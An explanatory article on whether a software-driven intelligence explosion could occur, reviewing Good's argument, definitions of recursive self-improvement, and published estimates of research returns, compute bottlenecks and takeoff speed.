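# Timelines for a software-driven intelligence explosion: how to judge whether feedback loops in AI development are closing

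## What a software-driven intelligence explosion is

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a hypothetical surge in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress arrive within months, without more or better chips. "Software" here means everything in AI development except the chips: algorithms, training data, code, and the way a laboratory runs its research. The companies that build the strongest AI systems already use those systems for much of their programming and many of their experiments, so some feedback from better AI to faster AI development already exists. Researchers disagree about how strong this feedback is and whether it could keep speeding up progress if a company hired nobody and added no computing power ("compute").

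### Good's argument

In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that people could have a sufficiently capable machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version usually cited is his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any that people can design. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

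The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to build a better one, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large or come quickly. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 points, however long the process continues. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects this and some thirty other formulations. Whether such a premise holds for AI research is an empirical question, which Good skipped over when he wrote "unquestionably".

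### One trip round the loop

I. J. Good imagined a machine designing another machine. Today's feedback loop operates within a company, and no program in it needs to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as a research process distributed across AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure.

Each cycle of the loop starts when a company finishes training a model and begins using it internally, often before releasing it. The model then takes on two kinds of work, which *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, calls engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. By mid-2026 Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code and could match skilled people at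 carrying out a well-specified experiment, while people still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days.

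Some of this work produces improvements for the next model, such as a training algorithm that needs less compute, cleaner data, new practice problems for training, or code that gets more out of the same chip. The company uses these to build its next model, either through a fresh training run or by training the existing model further. The new model replaces the old one in the research department, and the loop repeats. The loop's generation time is the time from one improvement to the next improvement made with its help.

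Software gains can enlarge the AI workforce even when the number of chips stays the same. The same chips can run more copies of a model if each copy needs less compute, or produce a more capable model if training becomes more efficient. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, which the paper treats as uncertain by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much compute to run as today's systems, which nobody can check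 yet.

Better chips also feed back into AI development, since they run better tools for designing chips. But that loop is slow, because manufacturing a new chip and building the data centres to house it usually takes years. A company can use an improved model or a faster algorithm almost at once. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) answer sceptics who focus on hardware by arguing that an acceleration through software would avoid the physical limits of manufacturing. It would still face some delays, because a large training run can take three months or more.

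Several frictions work against the loop:

- Diminishing returns: researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort.
- Compute: researchers have to test ideas on chips, and a fixed stock of chips allows only so many tests.
- Data: models learn from examples, and outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, good new examples may be slow or expensive to get.
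- Hard-to-automate tasks: if AI speeds up nine steps out of ten, the remaining step comes to set the pace, as human code review has begun to do at Anthropic.
- Slow processes: some work, long training runs above all, takes calendar time however clever the researcher is.

### Four states, and why the first year cannot separate them

"AI is improving AI" can describe four different situations, ordered here from weakest to strongest. In the first, AI assists research but progress is no faster than before, perhaps because AI helps with unimportant tasks or because something else is the bottleneck. In the second, AI speeds up progress. In the third, the speedup sustains itself, so progress keeps accelerating even with people and compute held fixed. In the fourth, an intelligence explosion, years of progress happen within months.

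Take a capability index, a single score built from many tests, that rose 10 points a year before AI did much research. AI then takes over a good part of the work, and the next year the index rises 20 points. Three continuations are possible:

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Accelerating | 20 | 30 | 45 | 95 |
| Fading | 20 | 15 | 11 | 46 |

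All three exceed the 30 points the old pace would have produced, and the first year is identical in all three. An observer at the end of that year could tell that AI has raised the pace, but not whether the rise will sustain itself. The best outside evidence so far is roughly of this kind. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

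The three paths correspond to three cases that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues analyse in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). They hold human labour and compute fixed and ask how a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency affects the flow of further improvements. Progress accelerates if the flow rises by more than 1% and fades if it rises by less. At exactly 1%, the pace stays constant, which they call a knife-edge.

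With inputs frozen, progress would stay steady only if the opposing forces balanced exactly. Yet steady progress is common in practice, because companies never freeze their inputs. According to estimates collected in the paper, staff at the leading laboratories has been growing two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. So a company whose index rises 20 points every year may well have a fading feedback loop and be making up the difference with new chips and new hires. Even yearly gains of 20, 30 and then 45 points would prove little if compute had tripled each year. Judging whether a loop is fading, steady or accelerating therefore requires data on inputs as well as on the pace of progress.

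A self-sustaining acceleration can also end. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of the work until improving those parts further makes little difference. Suppose the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient. However good AI systems are at improving it, they can at most double its efficiency, and further gains have to come from elsewhere. Progress also stalls when AI improves one necessary process but not another, because the unimproved process comes to account for nearly all the cost.

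Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It is not sufficient, because self-sustaining acceleration can still be too slow. On the accelerating path in the table, where the yearly gain grows by half each time, year 5 brings about 100 points. That is ten years of progress at the old pace, or a year's worth every five weeks, and it would count as an explosion by most readings. If the yearly gain grew by only 5% each time, the acceleration would still sustain itself, but the yearly gain would take more than thirty years to reach the same level.

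There is no settled line between these cases. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the onset of an explosion, and they list things to watch, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. But they give no threshold for any of these, and they concede in a note on the word "onset" that a precise definition is left to future work. The economists' paper defines an explosion more precisely, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This can happen in an equation, but no measurement could confirm it, because real hardware and experiments have speed limits. The looser definition is more useful for judging evidence, even though it doesn't specify exactly when an explosion begins.

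### Labour uplift and overall acceleration

AI tools can make an AI company's staff four times as productive while its models improve less than twice as fast. Labour uplift measures the gain in productivity. It is how many times faster the company's researchers would have to work without AI tools to get the same work done. Overall acceleration measures the gain in the speed of model improvement. It is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research.

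Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works through the conversion. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and Mythos is one of Anthropic's models.) Research needs both people and compute for experiments. The post assumes that research speed grows as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45, so a fourfold labour uplift with unchanged compute gives

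4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

times faster research. Research is in turn only part of AI progress. About a third, on the post's estimate, comes from spending more compute on training, and faster staff do nothing for that part. The overall acceleration is then

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

To double the overall pace, the company would need a labour uplift of about 5.3.

The post makes clear that the exponents are guesses and describes 0.7 and 0.3 as also somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, the same fourfold uplift yields an overall acceleration of about 2.1 or 1.3. The uplift needed for a doubling also depends on what is being doubled. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the same 0.55 and 0.45 but leaves out the growth of training runs, and finds that research itself would go twice as fast with an uplift of about 3.5.

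"Uplift" also has looser meanings, which give bigger numbers for the same situation. Quadrupling headcount helps less than having the same people work four times as fast, because large teams divide work badly. If last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, the labour uplift is probably below four, because people with AI tools take on small jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

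### What "recursive self-improvement" means, and to whom

The most common name for this is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a phrase that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines it as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. Others use the term more loosely or more strictly, and two of the nine economists classify these uses in a note for METR. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from what models can do to how models improve. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI autonomously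 builds its successor, from a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity gains of AI laboratories compound.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a company and still disagree on whether it has RSI, because they define RSI differently. By the least demanding definition, RSI arrived long ago, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that such a definition covers almost any technology in human history. RSI had not arrived by June 2026 under Anthropic's definition.

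The economists' more serious objection is that either autonomy or acceleration can occur without the other. They define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers, at equal cost. A company could pass that point and still see progress slow if new ideas became harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew. It might also keep its human staff because of regulation or because it is slow to change. Conversely, in one of the futures Anthropic sketches, gains compound while people still set the direction and judge results. A test for full autonomy would therefore miss some accelerations and sometimes indicate one when none had occurred.

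This is why the economists drop RSI as a technical term and use "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The term doesn't specify how much of the work people still do. Whether the condition holds depends on the strength of the feedback, which researchers can at least try to estimate. The economists' own rough calculation finds that the feedback has been too weak so far but is strengthening, and they do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough.

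### Fast and gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a gradual one takes years or decades. Older writing often calls these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs. A software-driven intelligence explosion is one route to a fast takeoff. A self-sustaining acceleration of 5% a year would produce a gradual takeoff.

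In the long-running dispute over whether takeoff will be slow or fast, people have not always measured the same thing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test in 2018 based on world output, as Cunningham records. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. But factories, clinical trials and laws can delay a better model's effect on the economy. AI capabilities could therefore explode inside one company while the next doubling of world output took four years, and Christiano's test would classify that takeoff as slow.

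## Estimates of whether research effort pays for itself

If AI systems did all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, better software would enlarge the AI workforce while further improvements became harder to find. Researchers express the balance between these effects as a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Most published central estimates are above 1, but nearly all of their ranges extend below 1.

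### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold comes from a growth equation that economists have used for innovation since the 1990s. Chan and colleagues write it for AI software as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of the software, for example how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps at any one moment, and β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

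growth rate = E^λ / A^β.

Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Doubling the quality already reached divides it by 2^β.

While people do the research, a company can keep software growing at a steady rate by hiring just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The growth rate of software (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (E) then equals λ/β. This ratio, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

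Full automation ties A and E together. If a better algorithm halves the compute a model needs to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β),

where c is another constant. Each doubling of software now raises the pace by a factor of 2^λ, through the larger workforce, and lowers it by a factor of 2^β, through harder problems. The pace rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

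Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an example in which software's first doubling takes one month. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress need not be slow at first even when r is below 1. With r = 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined.

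### What the estimates measured

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with frequent updates and a public testing record, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied in *Estimating Idea Production*. They measured output by converting each gain in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have produced the same gain, and input by the number of tests completed per day on the project's testing platform. They found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.83. The standard error of r is 0.15, so they could not rule out a true value of 1. Because the input is experiments rather than people, it is hard to infer from this result what more researchers would achieve.

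For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of efficiency improvement, and they used the number of people publishing in the field as the research input. One rate cannot determine several unknowns, so they started from a very broad prior for r (a 90% range of about 0.03 to 37) and narrowed it using the data. For computer vision, where the compute needed to train a model to a given accuracy had halved about every nine months, this gave an r of about 1.4.

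Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, made similar estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used publication counts as input and estimates of software efficiency as output. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Only one of the three 90% ranges, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The others are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

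Eth and Davidson combine the 2024 estimates with a rough figure for algorithms in general. The median algorithm family improved by 28% a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. They also allow for gains not counted in the efficiency figures, such as better training after the main run, and settle on a range of 1 to 4 for r. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case relevant to a software-driven explosion, in which hardware stops growing.

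Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the same computer vision figure and adjusts it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
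| No larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Easier ideas run out by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden then set a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in each direction. That range puts about 58% of the distribution above 1, which is why they give a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after full automation. The 60% figure is a considered judgement about r, but it rests on only one measurement of research effort, in the first row of the table.

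Cunningham and colleagues estimate this more directly in the September 2026 version of their paper. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

This shortcut is valid only if effort and efficiency have settled into steady growth together. For chess, it gave an r of 2.4, almost three times what Erdil and colleagues estimated from the full record. The result also depends heavily on which measure of progress is used. The economists cite another estimate, covering all AI software rather than just the main training stage, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. That would make r about 2.1. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute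 running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would raise measured effort and lower r.

| Source | Measure of effort | Measure of progress | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues: chess | Tests per day | Compute for a given playing strength | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors | Training compute for a given accuracy | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
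| Reinforcement learning | Authors | Training data for a given performance | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Authors | Solving speed | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | Authors | Solving speed | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill: three AI fields | Publications | Software efficiency | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–3.2 across the three |
| Eth and Davidson | Mostly authors | Several, with adjustments | none | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
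| Forethought | Authors | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute | Training compute for a given capability | 1 | none |

Two of the later estimates build on the 2024 computer vision result, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates use similar methods and data. The nine estimates are therefore not independent, and their agreement that r is probably somewhat above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems.

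### Before full automation

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. For the present, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slight increase in model capability raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With r = 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

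They compare this with Anthropic's recent history. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which the economists think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain is only about 9% per index point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is too little to close the loop.

But this conclusion depends on r. With the tenfold yearly efficiency growth and an r of 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% would exceed it. So the calculation cannot establish that the loop is still too weak, though it does show which quantities determine the answer.

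### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues calculate what the Ho and Whitfill estimates would imply if nothing else slowed progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

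A tenfold pace requires log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Adding up the nine doubling times gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The ninth doubling takes about two weeks.

The example starts at today's pace, with no sudden jump when AI takes over the research, so all of the acceleration comes from the loop. If the doublings continued in the same way, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, so the equation stops being believable at some point before then.

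The value of λ is also odd. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 for the economy as a whole, and Forethought uses 0.6 for AI research. Chess is the one software field with enough data to estimate λ separately, and the estimate there is 0.39.

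The estimates of λ and β come from the same data. Erdil and colleagues explain that when effort and software both grow exponentially, the data identify the ratio of λ to β but provide very little information about either one alone. A lower λ should therefore come with a lower β, which keeps r at about 1.39 but slows the acceleration. Capping λ at 1 without changing β would instead lower r to 0.99, and there would be no explosion. The table applies the same calculation to each case, always starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

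| Assumption | λ | β | r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' example | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| λ capped at 1, same β | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | never |
| λ capped at 1, same r | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| λ as in Forethought, same r | 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 37 months |
| Chess values | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 106% | never |

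With the chess values, progress slows gradually, so nine doublings take a little over four years, compared with about three years and five months at a constant pace.

The table also shows that r alone doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. With an r of 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace takes from 17 to 37 months, depending on how much researchers working in parallel reduce each other's productivity.

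### Why the true value could be different

The most serious problem is that compute grew alongside the research workforce. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from larger experiments, or from algorithms that only help much in large training runs. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Chan and colleagues expect the growth in compute to bias r upward. If the number of chips stopped growing, fewer such gains would be available.

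Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the compute available for training. Beyond that limit, adding researchers brings no further gains until more chips are available. They don't claim that AI works this way, but they cite evidence that training algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times a year for small ones.

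A fixed stock of chips also limits the number of experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can make up for this, but their results diverged. Ho and Whitfill note that if compute accounts for about two thirds of research input, and labour can only partly replace it, all their estimates should fall to a third of their value, which would put them all below 1.

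Counting authors is a poor way to measure research effort. A count for one field leaves out ideas borrowed from others, such as the residual connections used in language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. It also treats every author as equally productive. The estimate of r also depends on how the field is defined. A narrow count in a young field starts from a small base and grows quickly, which makes r look low, while a broad count grows more slowly but includes people who contributed nothing to the progress being measured.

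Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of data on the whole US economy, but they could not show, at the usual level of statistical significance, that the number of researchers affected productivity growth at all.

Then there is the question of what "software quality" means. The derivation needs A to track how much AI labour the chips can supply. Most of the AI estimates instead track how cheaply a company can train a model to a given level. Cheaper training gives the company a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many ordinary AI researchers a more capable one is worth. (A model by Tadepalli splits r in two along these lines, with separate conditions for wider ability and for cheaper AI labour.)

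Forethought assumes that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies. This is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Forethought's r depends heavily on this assumption, and without it would be about 0.85 even before the final deduction for easier ideas running out. The true figure could also be higher than two, since a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one brilliant researcher can.

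Economists have tested the growth equation mainly on economies and industries whose research inputs grew by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by hundreds or thousands within a few years.

### How large an explosion would be

Forethought uses its estimate of r to simulate what happens after full automation. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Compute stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden assume, based partly on surveys of AI researchers, that this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

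From there, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The simulation also limits how good software can become, with a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, and r falls towards zero as software approaches it. They set the ceiling by estimating how much less efficiently AI learns than a person does, then guessing how far human learning is from the best possible. They call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

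| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The first of these figures includes cases where progress speeds up once and never accelerates further, so it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software. The median initial jump, an eightfold speedup in software alone, therefore produces about four years of overall progress in one year, which passes the three-year mark even if the pace never rises again. Ten years of progress in one year usually requires r to stay above 1 for a long time and the ceiling to be far away.

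The initial jump may be too large, because weaker AI systems will already have sped up research before full automation and found many of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden ran a version with a gradual build-up and reached the same broad conclusion. Still, they describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

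Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on the existing data would add little, and they propose experiments instead. One would vary training data and algorithms one at a time to measure how much improvements in each contribute to software progress. If most of the progress came from data, an explosion would look less likely, because AI researchers might not be able to produce good new data as quickly as they produce ideas.

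In another, a laboratory would give different researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much they discovered. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with cheap experiments. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run one.

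*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what experiments can show. Current AI systems cannot do the whole research job, so experiments over the next year or two would probably show diminishing returns from the systems' contributions. That would reveal little about a later system that could do everything. The objection applies most to experiments that use AI systems as the researchers, and less to the test of whether small-scale results carry over to large runs, because that test concerns the algorithms themselves.

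Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheaper options. A laboratory could use AI labour in place of people in the randomised experiment, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The economists found no public data on the share spent running AI researchers. If a company spends efficiently, these shares indicate how much each input contributes, which the economists need to know to calculate the growth of research effort.

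## Limits from computing power and the length of a development cycle

The growth equation behind r leaves out the time that research takes and, in its simplest form, the compute that experiments need. Either could hold back the feedback loop even at a company where r is above 1.

### How far researchers can replace experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' salaries double relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same research for the least money will then use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so the ratio doesn't change.

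σ also determines what a company gains when researchers become abundant and compute does not. The table applies the standard constant-elasticity formula, with equal weight on labour and compute and a starting pace of 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
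| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

Below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra labour runs into a ceiling. Above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu put this formula into the growth equation for software and worked out when full automation would produce an explosion with compute held fixed. In terms of λ (the effect of extra research effort) and β (how fast ideas get harder to find), their conditions are:

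- If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β. This is the familiar r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 even after multiplying it by labour's share of research input.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

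These are conditions for growth that never stops accelerating. Taken literally, they rule out such growth when σ is 0.9, even if r is 4. But with σ at 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour still makes research ten times as fast, which is enough to fit years of progress into months for a while. So if σ is below 1, the maximum speed-up is what matters in practice.

### One dataset, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used headcounts from a business database, rental prices for chips, and wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job postings and salary websites. They checked how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

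One estimate treats raw compute as the research input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute are strong substitutes. The other uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which grow in size with the company's largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At a σ of 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

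The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If we use the price of compute, this means that they were substituting towards compute as it became cheaper. If we use the price of a near-frontier experiment, it suggests that they could not do without such experiments, because they spent a larger share on them even as they became more expensive.

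| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The 0.89 estimate is an important exception because it falls on the other side of 1, though only by about one standard error.

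The researchers had almost no figures for experiment compute, which is the weakest part of their data. A press report said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second method estimates the importance of an input that never varies in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices.

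Later figures cast doubt on the constant ratio. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, so some of it might count as training under the older split.

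A wrong ratio would do little harm if it were constant. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute meanwhile rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it could afford must have gone up. Neither value of σ deserves much weight. The exercise mainly shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as an experiment.

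### Whether experiments have to grow with the largest models

A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute for experiments, and its largest training run also takes 100 units. A useful test takes 1 unit, so the company can run 100 of them. Then its software becomes twice as efficient.

If tests on models of the old capability are still informative, each now takes half a unit, and the company can run 200. But perhaps a test is only informative if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest run. If the company keeps its largest run at 100 units to get a more capable model, each test still takes 1 unit, and the company can still run only 100. After ten such doublings, the company can run about 100,000 tests in the first case and 100 in the second. In the first case, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of AI researchers, even though the number of chips is fixed. In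 the second, a σ near 0 would keep the pace from rising.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses historical evidence to argue against the second case. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against a σ near 0, but it relies on the number of experiments the whole world can run. A leading company with a growing share of the chips may have been able to run as many large experiments as before.

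Small tests would solve the problem if they reliably predicted the results of large runs. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and they think more research could improve these predictions. They also warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, being able to test at a thousandth of full size gives a company a thousand times as many experiments, but this gain happens only once. The condition for an explosion stays the same unless the fraction of full size needed for a test keeps shrinking.

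AI researchers could also choose and design experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought expects large gains from this but does not measure them. The gains are limited, because a company that already makes the best use of every experiment can go faster only by running more. Researchers who are smarter or faster, not just more numerous, might get further. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and their median answer was six times. Economic estimates of σ leave out such gains because they mostly compare firms with different numbers of workers.

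Some improvements need few compute-heavy experiments, such as better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model) or data that the model generates for its own training. An explosion would need only one of these routes to remain available. Generated data is mainly an option in fields where answers can be checked.

Epoch AI researchers had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7. At that value, unlimited labour would make software progress only about six times as fast. Estimates from the wider economy imply maximum speed-ups of between 2 and about 100 times. Forethought replies that these estimates cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies roughly twofold, whereas an explosion would raise it many thousandfold. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms have time to reorganise around whatever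 has become abundant. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory within weeks.

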